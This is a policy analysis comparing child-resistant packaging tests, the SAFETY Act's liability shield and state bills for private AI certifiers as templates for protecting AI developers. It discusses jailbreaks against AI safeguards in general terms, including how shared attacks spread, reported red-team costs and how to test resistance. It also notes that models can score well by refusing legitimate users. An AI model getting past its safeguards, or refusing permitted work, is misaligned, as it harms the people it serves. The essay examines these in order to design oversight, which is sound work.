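Because the packaging is tested with children, the commission doesn't have to judge designs, and a complicated cap doesn't pass just because it looks secure. In each group, no more than 20 percent of the children can come from one site, and no tester can test more than 30 percent of them. These limits make it harder for a manufacturer to get a good result from an unusual group of children or a tester who discourages them.

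The demonstration matters because children watch their parents open medicine. A cap that worked only until children saw how to open it would soon stop working at home. The second round measures how much protection remains after children have been shown.

The adult test also protects children, because adults leave off caps that are too hard to open. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) describes a survey of about 3,000 consumers, in which 313 had left a child-resistant cap off and 232 had replaced one with an ordinary cap. Difficulty was the reason for 42 percent of those who left the cap off and 59 percent of those who replaced it.

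Until the 1990s, the adults in the test were between 18 and 45. When the commission had 800 people of that age try typical reclosable packages that had passed, between 22 and 64 percent found them difficult, depending on the type. The commission switched to older adults to eliminate the hardest designs, expecting that more people would then use the caps properly.

The test therefore limits both how many children can open a package and how many adults cannot, so a manufacturer cannot pass by making a package that nobody can open. For adults who still cannot open the packages, the law allows two exceptions. They can ask a pharmacist for ordinary packaging, and manufacturers can sell one size of a nonprescription product in an ordinary package with a warning label.

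### Whether the caps saved lives

Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the commission, published the best-known estimate in 1996. According to Packaging World's *CR packaging matters*, Rodgers used national cause-of-death statistics to compare actual deaths with the number projected without the packaging requirements. For oral prescription drugs, the packaging saved an estimated 460 children under five between 1974 and 1992, cutting deaths by 45 percent. Those figures imply about 560 deaths instead of roughly 1,020, or 24 fewer a year.

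An estimate like this depends on the projection, because child deaths from accidents of all kinds were falling. Another staff analysis, the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, allowed for that decline and for changes in how much medicine people used. It estimated that the packaging had saved about 700 children from fatal poisoning by aspirin or prescription drugs. Both estimates came from the agency that runs the program, but they have some outside support. *Chasing red herrings*, a study of how long children take to open medicine vials, cites a systematic review that also associated the packaging with lower child mortality.

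The economist W. Kip Viscusi had reached a much less favorable conclusion in 1984. Viscusi found that the 1972 requirement for aspirin had no significant effect on aspirin poisoning rates, while poisonings from painkillers as a whole rose alarmingly. Viscusi's explanation was that parents had become less careful, an argument developed further in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*. Some parents left the caps off because they were hard to open. Others trusted "child-proof" bottles too much and left medicine within reach, including products that had no safety cap.

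These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Viscusi looked at poisonings and Rodgers counted deaths. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, a review of the medical evidence, describes the packaging mainly as a way to delay children until an adult can intervene. A child who swallows two pills before a parent arrives might still appear in the poisoning figures but is much less likely to die.

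Poisonings from other painkillers may also have risen because more families kept those products at home, even if parents were as careful as before. Viscusi's data did not directly measure how parents stored medicine.

The commission's survey supports part of Viscusi's argument, since people left difficult caps off. But that is a reason to make caps easier to use, as the commission later did, rather than to abandon them. Complacency is harder to rule out. A study in Contemporary Pediatrics' *Caregivers to blame for half of kids poisoned by prescription medications* (2020) found that more than half of the young children poisoned by prescription pills took them after an adult had removed them from the packaging. This shows how often adults defeat the protection, but not whether the caps made them careless. The study also could not include children who tried a cap and gave up.

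The evidence that the packaging reduced deaths is fairly strong, and Viscusi's argument is a good reason to measure harm as well as test performance. Parents who see a chatbot refuse a dangerous request might similarly supervise their children less, which would make easily bypassed refusals more harmful than no refusals in some homes.

### Where a pass mark stops helping

A voluntary standard for laundry detergent packets lets manufacturers make the containers child-resistant in any of six ways and does not require the federal test. Nationwide Children's Hospital (2024) found that young children's exposures to the packets had fallen less than expected, and named this flexibility as one likely reason. The standard still seems to have helped, along with public awareness campaigns and changes to the products. Researchers would need to compare packets in different containers to know how much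 the missing test mattered.

A good test also doesn't protect children from products it doesn't cover. *Study Finds Household Cleaning Products Remain a Leading Source of Child Injury* (Nationwide Children's Hospital, 2026) reports that emergency departments treated an estimated 240,800 children aged five or younger for injuries from cleaning products between 2007 and 2022. It recommends that spray bottles and other accessible containers meet child-resistant standards. AI safeguards have similar gaps when developers restrict one dangerous subject much more effectively than another.

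Manufacturers also have little reason to exceed a fixed mark. Scientific American's *Why a Safety Device That Can Stop Overdoses by Kids* describes flow restrictors, small valves that slow the liquid coming out of a medicine bottle if someone leaves the cap loose or a child pries it off. They cost pennies, and federal rules already require restricted flow for some furniture polishes. In 2008 the epidemiologist Budnitz brought drug makers and regulators together to promote the valves, but they did not become common.

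### What passing does in a lawsuit

US courts usually treat a safety regulation as a minimum, so an injured person can argue that a careful company would have done more. The packaging act does not expressly give manufacturers immunity for passing the test. It stops states from setting different packaging standards, but since 2008 federal law has barred the commission from interpreting the act as blocking claims for damages. That bar does not apply to judges, so a manufacturer could still argue in court that a verdict against a cap that passed the test would amount to a different state standard.

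The Texas Supreme Court accepted an argument of this kind in a case about cigarette lighters, which come under a separate law, the Consumer Product Safety Act. A five-year-old boy had accidentally set fire to his six-year-old sister Brittany Carter's dress with a BIC lighter. The lighter's design met a federal rule that at least 85 percent of children in a test must be unable to operate it. Quimbee's *BIC Pen Corporation v. Carter* explains that the commission rejected a stricter mark because it would have made lighters less useful, less acceptable to consumers and disproportionately expensive.

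A jury found the lighter defective and awarded compensation and $2 million in punitive damages. In April 2008, the court threw out the claim that the design was defective, according to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon. A verdict requiring a safer design would in effect have imposed a stricter standard than the one the commission chose. BIC won this point even though the Consumer Product Safety Act has a clause, quoted by FindLaw from another federal case, that preserves other legal claims against companies that comply.

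The family had also claimed that this particular lighter had a manufacturing defect. In 2011, the court held that federal law did not block that claim, but found too little evidence that the defect had caused the fire, according to Midpage's summary. Passing the test therefore protected BIC from claims about the lighter's design, but not from claims that a particular lighter didn't match that design.

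BIC also used the pass mark to argue that a single failure proved little. Its lawyer told the Texas Supreme Court that, under the rules, it is expected and even intended that many young children will manage to work a lighter of this kind. The argument has some force, because if the rules allow some failures, courts cannot treat each one as proof of a bad design. But if courts accept it too readily, a company whose lighter passes has no legal reason to protect the remaining 15 percent of children, even when it could do so for pennies.

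An AI developer with a performance-based shield could make the same argument about a successful jailbreak. The distinction between a design and an individual product would help the injured person if the developer tested a model with all its filters on but released it with one off.

### Attackers who learn and publish

A cap that passed 20 years ago would probably pass today, because three- and four-year-olds are about as good at opening bottles as they were in 1970. An AI model's test result can go out of date within weeks, because people who attack AI systems share what they learn.

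Sharing also changes what a percentage means. Suppose 1,000 people attack a model separately, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of finding a jailbreak. On average, five would succeed, so a test that counted attackers would give the safeguard a 99.5 percent success rate. But there is a 99 percent chance that at least one person will succeed, and if that person publishes the method, all 1,000 can use it until the developer blocks it. A child who works out how to open a medicine bottle doesn't make the bottles in other households any less safe.

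The 80 percent mark would therefore be far too lenient for AI safeguards against weapons, especially since one successful attacker could injure hundreds of people. It fits safeguards against self-harm better, because the person at risk is usually a user with no special skill. Even then, a ten-minute test would be too short to account for a user who keeps trying for months.

The demonstration is the part of the packaging test best suited to testing safeguards against attackers who share their methods. A tester could give people the most effective published jailbreaks and measure how many still fail to get dangerous help. That would show whether a safeguard depends on attackers not knowing its weaknesses. The tester would have to repeat the test as new jailbreaks appeared.

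AI developers can fix a model that they run themselves for every user at once, while a weak bottle cap stays in the home until somebody throws it out. A test could therefore measure how quickly a developer blocks a new jailbreak as well as how long the model resists attack.

Other features of the packaging test do not depend on who the attackers are. The rule for blister packs counts access to a harmful amount as a failure, and a test of an AI model could similarly ignore jailbreaks that produce only harmless or useless answers. Any red-teaming would benefit from limits on how much of a test one person can run. It would also benefit from a check on legitimate users, since a model can score well against attackers by also refusing legitimate biologists.

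Packaging must also keep working after the usual number of openings and closings, and while in contact with the product inside. The equivalent for an AI model would be testing it over long conversations and with the settings customers use.

The commission's rulemaking process would be too slow to keep such a test current. The commission began work on changing the adult panel in January 1983, issued the final rule in July 1995 and gave manufacturers until January 1998 to comply. Children's abilities barely changed in those 15 years, so the delay did not make the child test obsolete. But if an AI test took even one year to update, for much of that year it would measure resistance to attacks that people had already improved.

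## The SAFETY Act: a liability shield that asks for evidence of effectiveness

The SAFETY Act, which became law in November 2002 as part of the Homeland Security Act, offers the kind of trade that an AI liability shield would. A company that sells technology to prevent terrorist attacks or limit their damage can volunteer for a government review, and if it passes, it faces much less liability after an attack. Manufacturers of medicine bottles, by contrast, have to pass the test with children whether or not it helps them in court.

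Congress feared that the risk of lawsuits would lead companies to keep useful products off the market. An attacker who gets a bomb past a scanner can rarely pay for the damage, so the victims have a reason to sue the scanner's manufacturer. An AI developer is in a similar position after someone uses a jailbreak to plan an attack. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) grants liability protection in advance, so a seller knows most of what it risks before it signs a contract.

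### Designation: a cap on damages

DHS offers two main levels of protection, designation and certification. For designation, the United States Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023) lists seven criteria:

- prior use by the federal government, or demonstrated "substantial utility and effectiveness"
- availability for immediate deployment
- extraordinarily large or unquantifiable potential liability for the seller
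- a substantial likelihood that nobody will deploy the technology without the protection
- the size of the risk to the public if nobody deploys it
- all feasible scientific studies of whether it can substantially reduce harm
- effectiveness in defending against terrorism

Prior use by the government can therefore substitute for demonstrated effectiveness. DHS's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006) also let officials weigh the criteria as they see fit and approve a technology that fails one or more of them. However, *Designations*, a page on the department's website, requires a technology to demonstrate its effectiveness in operational testing or through prior use.

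In return, the Act caps the seller's liability for one attack at the amount of liability insurance DHS requires it to carry. If DHS requires $50 million of insurance and an attack does $400 million of harm, the victims together can recover at most $50 million from the seller. DHS cannot require more insurance than the seller can reasonably buy, or so much that the premiums would unreasonably distort the product's price. The cap stays the same even if the seller lets its policy lapse.

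Designation also limits what victims can recover and whom they can sue. Courts cannot award punitive damages, and they must subtract from any award the insurance payments or government benefits that a victim receives. Only people with physical injuries can recover for pain and suffering. DHS also interprets the act to mean that victims can sue only the seller. Under that reading, if a designated metal detector missed a weapon at a stadium, victims could not sue the stadium over the detector's failure.

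None of this applies unless the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that the attack was an act of terrorism.

### Certification: a defense that only deception defeats

For certification, DHS must also conduct a "comprehensive review" of the technology's design. It must be satisfied that the technology will work as intended, meets the seller's specifications and is safe to use. The seller supplies safety and hazard analyses, which should cover the dangers of a false alarm, according to DHS's *Application for SAFETY Act Certification*. For an AI developer, the equivalent of the false-alarm analysis would be an account of over-refusal.

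A certified seller gets a rebuttable presumption that the government contractor defense applies. The Supreme Court established the modern version of that defense in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), which limited the liability of companies that build equipment to the government's specifications. Under the SAFETY Act, a company can use the defense even if it designed the product itself and sold it to a private customer. DHS reads the defense as blocking claims over defective design and failure to warn, so victims with those claims would not even get the insured amount.

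Victims can overcome the presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct when it submitted information to DHS. The regulations require clear and convincing evidence that the seller deliberately intended to deceive the department. Proving that the product did not work or that the seller was reckless is not enough, although recklessness would have defeated the shield in Illinois Senate Bill 3444. A seller that discovered a serious flaw a week after certification and kept quiet would apparently keep the presumption, because it did not deceive DHS while applying.

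DHS has a third, temporary level for promising technologies that need more testing. A one-page summary from DHS describes the evidence it expects for each:

| Level | Evidence of effectiveness | Main protection | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing | Potential, but needs more proof | Damages cap for identified tests | Up to 3 years |
| Designation | Proven, with confidence that it is repeatable | Damages cap | 5 to 8 years |
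| Certification | Consistently proven, with high confidence that it will last | Damages cap and contractor defense | Same as the designation |

A company can qualify for a higher level of approval as its evidence improves. Defense Advancement's *AeroDefense Achieves DHS SAFETY Act Designation* reports that a maker of drone detectors received developmental approval in 2019 and a full designation later.

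### What applicants submit

DHS approvals can be specific to particular models. In March 2022, DHS approved a line of walk-through metal detectors made by Garrett. According to DHS's *Approved Technologies*, the designation covers four models, but the certification covers only one of them, the PD-6500i. The entry does not explain why. DHS's *FAQs* suggest, as a general rule, designation for technologies with some operational record and certification for those with substantial use.

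DHS's *SAFETY Act Application Kit* requires a company like Garrett to define its product precisely, without marketing claims, and to support each performance claim with documents such as test results, incident reports or customer feedback. The company also has to describe its insurance, project its revenue and give a plausible scenario in which victims of an attack would sue it. For certification, the maker of a detector can submit figures such as the probability of detecting a weapon and the rate of false alarms. A representative then signs a notarized declaration that the information is true.

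Reviewers from federal agencies, national laboratories and universities assess the application. DHS aims to check that the application is complete within 30 days and to decide within another 90, although it can take 45 more. Applicants have no right to appeal. DHS defended that rule in 2006 by pointing out that applicants can answer reviewers' concerns during the process and sell their products without approval.

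The kit says that DHS "will not ordinarily conduct tests" and will judge the application mainly on what the company provides. DHS's *FAQs* say that the office does not accept samples and has not adopted technical standards for its evaluations. In its guidance on test plans, DHS asks applicants to consider which performance measures, conditions and scenarios suit their technology. A company could choose flattering ones, though reviewers can ask for more information and consider results from independent laboratories.

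The act therefore calls for evidence of performance but sets no pass mark like the 85 percent in the packaging rules. Some sellers supply something close to one. According to a later list in DHS's *Approved Technologies*, every protected model of Delta Scientific's vehicle barriers was crash-tested under standards from ASTM International or the State Department.

Guards and security procedures are much harder to test. According to the kit, companies that sell services should emphasize the quality of their process, using evidence such as audits, exercises, case histories and checks that staff follow the rules. Designation is therefore closer to a test of process for these applicants, who make up a large part of the program. Of ten designations that DHS granted between late April and early July 2026, eight were for services or security programs, including five at stadiums and arenas. A stadium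 owner can qualify because DHS treats a company that uses its own technology as both the seller and the customer.

A good process may still be the best available sign that guards will stop an attack. Attacks on stadiums are too rare to show which security programs work better, and a season without one could mean that the guards deterred attackers or that nobody planned an attack. DHS could learn more by sending testers through the gates with dummy weapons. The kit lists penetration tests among the evidence applicants may submit, but does not require them.

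### Renewal and changes to the product

A designation lasts five to eight years, and the seller can apply to renew it during the last two. Expiry affects only later sales, so anything sold while the designation was in force stays protected for as long as the customer uses it. In 2006, three commenters wanted designations to last at least ten years or never expire. DHS refused because a technology's effectiveness depends on the threats it faces, and both the threats and the insurance market change.

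Sellers were more worried about losing protection by modifying their products. Under an earlier version of the rule, a seller automatically lost its protection if it made, without approval, any change that could significantly reduce the technology's safety or effectiveness. Commenters called this a "grave concern," because a plaintiff might argue years later that some routine change had ended the protection.

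DHS conceded most points. A seller must now report only changes that take the product outside the description in its designation. If DHS does not respond within 60 days, the changes count as approved. Protection never ends automatically or retroactively. These rules give sellers certainty, but a product can become less effective while still fitting its description. An older DHS filing, the *1640-0001 SAFETY Act Supporting Statement*, estimated about 30 modification notices a year for the whole program.

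### The program's record and its critics

DHS approved six technologies in the program's first 16 months, up to February 2005. It then simplified its procedures and approved another 68 in the next 14 months. In 2025 it approved 75, according to UAS Vision's *DHS Science and Technology Directorate*, which reproduces the department's review of the year. SecurityInfoWatch's *Tech Trends* cites a DHS figure of more than 1,000 approved technologies.

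These numbers show that companies will submit evidence in return for protection, which the packaging law could not show. To judge how demanding the reviews are, we would also need to know how many applications DHS turns down. Outsiders would struggle to find that out, because DHS treats even the existence of an application as confidential.

The evidence is also secret. DHS publishes only a paragraph about each approved technology, with no detection rates or test reports. It has good reasons for some of this secrecy, since the files contain trade secrets and could help terrorists get past a scanner. Eight commenters in 2006 wanted stronger confidentiality. But a stadium operator choosing between two approved detectors cannot compare their results, and victims cannot easily tell whether a seller deceived DHS. They would probably need a court order to see the application, which the regulations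 allow.

Buyers may also read too much into an approval. Evolv's *Recognized for Industry-Leading Excellence* describes the designation of the company's Express scanner as "validating its reliability at detecting concealed weapons." DHS says that neither designation nor certification is an endorsement and that sellers must not use them misleadingly.

Certification relies on the applicant's own data, but a company that lies to get certified risks losing the contractor defense when it is sued. This safeguard is only partial. Selective testing is harder to punish than lying, because a seller that ran only easy tests and described them accurately would not have deceived anyone.

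DHS conceded in 2006 that the program might lower the average effectiveness of anti-terrorism technology. It reasoned that when liability is severe, companies develop only the few products with the highest demand, which may be especially effective, whereas with protection, more products reach the market, including weaker ones. DHS tentatively concluded that the public would still benefit, because fear of lawsuits was holding back too many useful products. It did not estimate either effect.

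Nobody can yet say how well the shield works in court. *6 U.S.C. § 441 (Administration)*, a page on the designation criteria in Counsel Stack's legal database, lists one related case, a 2021 suit against the Transportation Security Administration. Other cases may exist, but the act's main protections apply only after an attack, and they also require an approved technology and a determination by the Secretary. Judges have therefore had few chances to decide what counts as deceiving DHS, or whether a seller is still protected after its product changes.

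### How the comparison with AI holds up

Among the sellers that DHS approves, a stadium owner is probably the most like an AI developer. Both use several layers of protection and face lawsuits when an outsider gets through them. Unlike a stadium, though, a model whose safeguards fail may provide the help that makes an attack possible. The SAFETY Act protects products that exist to reduce danger, and an AI version would extend that protection to the product that creates the danger.

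A company that sells only filters to AI developers would fit the act better. The act covers information technology designed for the specific purpose of preventing terrorism, which presumably excludes a general-purpose chatbot but might already include a filter that blocks help with biological weapons.

The original reason for the shield is also weaker for AI. Leading developers already release powerful models and build layered safeguards without it, so they would struggle to show that they need it to deploy those safeguards. An AI law could make this need a mandatory criterion, but developers could easily claim it, and regulators would find the claim hard to check.

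Unlike full immunity, the insurance requirement would leave victims with some compensation. It would also give insurers a reason to inspect the safeguards, because they would pay claims up to the cap. But the cap depends on what insurers are willing to sell, and some already exclude AI risks. If OpenAI's reported cover of up to $300 million set the limit, victims of a $1 billion disaster would recover less than a third of their losses.

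In the cost model, the developer's choice then depends heavily on the agency's judgment. Suppose the cap is $300 million and the chance of paying for a harm (q) is 0.8. Refusals without a designation cost the developer $34 million a year, as before, and tested safeguards with a designation cost $22.4 million. The developer therefore chooses tested safeguards if the agency approves nothing weaker. If the agency also approves refusals, their cost falls to $11.6 million and the developer chooses them instead.

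The agency can make some mistakes without removing this incentive. Tested safeguards remain the cheaper choice as long as weak refusals have less than about a 52 percent chance of approval. But DHS lets unsuccessful applicants reapply and does not hold earlier rejections against them. If reviewers wrongly approved 30 percent of weak applications, and each attempt were independent, a developer would have a 66 percent chance of approval within three attempts. An AI agency should therefore count earlier rejections against an applicant, or at least keep them on file for the next reviewer.

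The agency could also run its own tests. FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on queries for its random search for jailbreaks in Grok 4.5, far less than it would cost to stage realistic attacks on a stadium. But metal detectors are easy to test too, and DHS still usually relies on the seller's data, so a legislature would have to require the testing. The agency could then publish how long experts took to break a safeguard, but not how they did it, which would avoid much of the secrecy around SAFETY Act approvals.

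DHS certified one of Garrett's four designated detectors. Approval this specific would suit AI well. An agency could protect a developer against claims over biological weapons but not over cyberattacks, where the same model's safeguards might be much weaker.

The SAFETY Act's timetable would not suit AI. SecureBio's first findings on GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's new versions both came within 11 days of the testers getting access. In that time, DHS might still have been checking that the application was complete. A filter could also keep matching its official description for five years while attackers shared ways around it. The developmental level is a better starting point because DHS can end it at any time, but even its usual limit of three years is far too long without retesting.

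The SAFETY Act avoids one weakness of the RISE Act and SB 3444, which give developers little reason to look for flaws. An applicant that has never tested its technology and has no record of using it has little evidence to submit. But after approval, a seller gains little legally by looking for new weaknesses, and its duty to report changes does not cover weaknesses it finds in an unchanged product. Requiring AI developers to report serious new jailbreaks would help, but only if someone also had to keep looking for them.

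## Independent verification of AI systems: who would certify, and for what protection

Under the SAFETY Act, a government department decides which products receive legal protection. Several recent proposals would give most of that work to private organizations, which the government would license to assess AI systems. People harmed by a system that passed would find it harder to sue. Legislators in California, Ohio and Minnesota have introduced such bills. California has enacted one, but without its original liability shield.

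### Ball's framework

Policy researcher Dean Ball proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a legislature create a commission to license private certifiers. Certifiers would need technical expertise and independence from the AI industry. A developer could choose a certifier, meet its published standards and undergo an annual audit. In return, the developer would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models.

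A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would get no protection. This is slightly stricter than Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which excluded only reckless and intentional conduct. A certifier could also withdraw protection from developers that broke its rules. If a certifier was negligent, for example by ignoring violations, the commission could revoke its license, and every developer it had certified would lose protection.

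Ball deliberately lets certifiers choose how they assess models. One might hire people to attack a model, while another might mostly review documents. Ball hopes to encourage resistance to jailbreaks, among other safeguards, but the framework sets no minimum level of resistance. Lawmakers could later judge certifiers by results, such as the number of injuries involving models they had certified. That would work for common harms, but catastrophes are rare enough that a lax certifier could go many years without one.

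What counts as misuse is also unclear. OpenAI argues that Adam Raine broke its terms of use by discussing suicide with ChatGPT. If breaking the terms counted as misuse, a certified developer could use the safe harbor as a defense against a lawsuit from a family like his, although Ball mainly discusses users who harm other people.

### Why Ball wants fewer lawsuits over misuse

Ball compares AI to the telephone network and the electricity grid. Someone who loses money to telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, because people can misuse such a basic technology in too many ways for its provider to be liable for them all. Tort law usually limits liability to foreseeable harms. But people use intelligence in everything they do, so Ball doubts that this limit would protect a company that sells human-level AI from much liability.

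Ball also expects victims to sue whichever company has the most money. The AI agent Manus, for instance, came from a Chinese startup and used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business deployed Manus and it harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, even if it had done little to cause the harm. Judges and juries without AI expertise would write the first safety standards, one case at a time. Ball fears that a single bad ruling could set the US industry back in its competition with China.

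The telephone comparison is imperfect because a phone company carries words its customers choose, while a chatbot composes the answer, and its developer can screen requests before the model responds. Negligence law also makes developers liable only when their carelessness caused the harm, not for every foreseeable misuse.

Ball's concern about uncertainty is more persuasive. Developers do not yet know what a jury will expect of their safeguards, and a certifier could tell them in advance. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with 85 percent under the federal program for vaccine injuries. But the vaccine program has a fund to pay the people it prevents from suing, and Ball's framework does not.

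Ball also offers two weaker forms of protection. One is the safe harbor with a ceiling, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that ceiling, developers would get either a presumption of reasonable care or nothing. A court would need an estimate of the damage before it knew whether the lawsuit could proceed, so Ball suggests the statute name a neutral party to make one. The other is the rebuttable presumption against all tort claims, though Ball expects some developers would not think it worth the trouble of certification.

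### California's SB 813: from a complete defense to a piece of evidence

Ball was a fellow at Fathom, an organization that sponsored California's SB 813 and hoped to become a certifier under it. The bill, by Senator Jerry McNerney, initially offered much broader protection than Ball's framework. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version gave defendants a complete defense to claims for injury or property damage if a designated organization had certified the AI system, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

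The defense covered companies that used a certified system as well as those that developed it. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but sends its cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could not sue the company or the software's developer. The committee warned that companies would have a reason not to examine certified systems, because knowing about a danger might make harm look intentional.

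The state attorney general would have chosen the certifiers, partly by judging their plans to develop measurable standards. But the bill set no level of protection that an AI system had to reach, and the attorney general could not modify a certifier's plan.

McNerney then agreed to weaken the shield. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the version of May 1, 2025, gave developers only a presumption that they had exercised reasonable care. Admissible evidence to the contrary could overcome that presumption, so certification would have made little difference in most negligence cases.

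The bill lost even that presumption in January 2026, according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). TechNet, a technology trade association, then objected that the bill lacked "clear incentives," as the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) records. The objection is fair, because reputation would have been a developer's main reason to submit to outside scrutiny.

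The bill came closest to a performance test in June 2026, when it had two tiers of standards. For the higher tier, auditors would have checked whether an AI system achieved "demonstrable outcomes" that promoted safety and security, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). A new state commission would have written the standards. Legislators removed the commission and the two tiers before passing the bill on August 30, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9.

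The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by January 1, 2028. These organizations must show that they can assess AI risks and choose suitable metrics. The audits the law defines examine the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law, but the law doesn't require AI systems to reach a measured level of protection or developers to hire a verifier. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

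The only part of the liability shield that remains is a sentence about evidence, under which the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A developer can tell the jury about its audit, and the plaintiff can reply that the auditor never tried to break the safeguards. The Consumer Attorneys of California supported much the same approach in 2025, when they opposed the original defense, arguing that courts could already consider whether a company had met a certifier's standards.

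The sentence mentions the audit but not its findings, so a developer might seek credit for an audit that went badly. A plaintiff would presumably demand the findings, which could show that the developer knew its safeguards were weak. Because audits are voluntary, a developer that fears this can choose not to have one.

### Targets in Ohio and Minnesota, a study in Virginia

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* has stricter measurement requirements. An organization that wants a license must list the risks it will verify and define an acceptable level of mitigation for each. It must also propose measurable outcomes, targets, data sources and methods, and explain how it will keep checking that AI systems meet the targets. The attorney general can license the organization only for the risks that its plan handles adequately.

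That comes close to a performance test, but each certifier proposes its own pass mark. If a certifier required models to refuse 95 percent of plainly worded harmful requests, all four models in FAR.AI's July 2026 test would have passed, including the one FAR.AI broke for $58. Whether the attorney general would reject such a target would depend on the office's technical expertise. Certifiers would also have to decide which attacks to count, and that choice matters more than the percentage.

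A developer with a verified system would get a presumption against liability, but only for the risk that the certifier had verified. To overcome the presumption, a plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence of particular kinds of misconduct, and would have to show that it was a proximate cause of the injury. Such misconduct would include recklessness, misleading the certifier, hiding a known weakness in a safeguard, and ignoring a fix that the certifier had ordered, but not ordinary carelessness.

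Suppose an amateur gets past a verified model's refusals in ten minutes and uses its help to injure 50 people. The victims prove that a competitor's inexpensive filter would have stopped the attack. Under the Ohio bill, they would still lose if the developer had been honest with its certifier and both had relied on a weak test. This protection is closer to immunity than to California's abandoned presumption, so much depends on how good the certifier's targets are.

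The bill addresses two problems that the SAFETY Act handles poorly. Developers must report newly discovered risks or they may lose their protection, and certifiers can update their tests as soon as they notify the attorney general, which would help when attackers find new jailbreaks. But the attorney general has six months to reject a change, so a poor one could remain in force for that long.

The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* (2026) lists Fathom and the scholar Gillian Hadfield among the bill's supporting witnesses in March 2026. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had earlier proposed the "regulatory markets" that inspired Ball. The bill was still in a House committee in late May.

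The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026) has nearly the same requirements for metrics and targets, but no rules for rebutting its presumption against liability. The presumption could be as weak as California's abandoned one or as strong as Ohio's, depending on how much evidence the courts demanded.

Virginia has so far only ordered a study, which creates no certifiers and gives developers no protection. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to investigate and recommend a licensing system, and the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

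| Proposal | What the certifier must do | Effect on a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's framework | Audit developers yearly against its own standards | Blocks tort claims over misuse |
| SB 813, March 2025 | Check for heightened care and best practices | Complete defense unless the misconduct was intentional |
| SB 813, May 2025 | Check for heightened care and best practices | Presumption of reasonable care, fairly easy to rebut |
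| SB 813, June 2026 | Check outcomes, for the higher tier | None |
| SB 813, as enacted | Review controls and processes | Jury may consider the audit |
| Ohio HB 628 | Measure results against its own targets | Presumption against liability, hard to rebut |
| Minnesota SF 4636 | Measure results against its own targets | Presumption against liability, with no rules for rebutting it |
| Virginia HB 797 | Not yet decided | None |

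### Who pays the certifier

A certifier that often denies its clients certification will probably lose them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee called this an inherent conflict of interest and predicted that certifiers competing for business would lower their standards. Under the version of the bill it reviewed, each certifier would also have audited its own independence.

The enacted California law lets a verifier charge market rates to the companies it assesses but prohibits fees that depend on the result, such as a bonus for a favorable report. A developer can still hire a different verifier the next year, which gives a verifier that wants to keep the contract a reason to report favorably.

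Ending direct payments from developers to evaluators would help more. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange pooled funding, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But a developer that could still choose its evaluator could pick the most lenient one, so the pool's managers would have to make the choice.

Certifiers' staff may have conflicts of interest too, because many of the people who understand AI safeguards have worked for AI companies and may own their shares. Ball suggests making staff sell those shares, limiting how many of them come from the industry, and keeping recent industry employees off a certifier's board. But TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce argued that excluding the industry would leave certifiers without practical knowledge of how safeguards work at scale.

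Supporters reply that certifiers would have reputations to protect. The Transparency Coalition points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books and collapsed when the fraud came out. The example is only partly reassuring, because the risk of ruin did not stop Andersen from approving the books. A lax AI certifier might be easier to catch than a lax auditor, since outsiders can attack a public model the day after it is certified and publish how long its safeguards lasted.

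### Competition to be lenient

Ball wants several certifiers to compete so that none becomes slow, expensive or needlessly strict. But developers might strongly prefer a lenient certifier. In the cost model, if certification brings full immunity, a lenient certifier lets a developer spend $2 million a year on refusals instead of $20 million on tested safeguards. The lenient certifier could therefore charge up to $18 million a year more than a strict competitor and still attract the developer.

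Ball's answer is that if the commission revokes a certifier's license, all of the certifier's clients lose protection. Whether this is enough depends on whether they also lose protection for the harm that prompted the revocation, which Ball does not settle. The Ohio bill protects a developer if its system had verification from a licensed organization at the time of the injury, so a later revocation would not help the people already hurt.

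Suppose five developers whose only safeguards are refusals share a lenient certifier. Each has a 4 percent chance of a catastrophe in a given year, so the chance of at least one catastrophe among them is about 18 percent. Assume that the commission then always revokes the certifier's license, that each developer goes a year without protection, and that the chance of paying for a harm (q) is 0.8. A developer's cheapest option during that year is to use tested safeguards, which bring its total cost to $28 million, $26 million more than it was paying. With an 18 percent chance of revocation, the expected extra cost is a little under $5 million a year, far less than the $18 million the developer saves by choosing the lenient certifier.

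If revocation also removed protection for the original harm, a developer with weak refusals would expect to pay another $32 million a year in damages, so it would do better with tested safeguards and a strict certifier. A legislature that wants Ball's rule to work should apply it to the harm that exposed the certifier.

The commission also has to be willing to revoke licenses. Fathom told California legislators that only a handful of organizations, itself included, were likely to qualify as certifiers. If most developers relied on one or two of them, revoking a license would suddenly expose much of the industry to lawsuits, so officials might hesitate. Having few certifiers would reduce the pressure on them to be lenient, but it would also remove much of the competition that Ball values.

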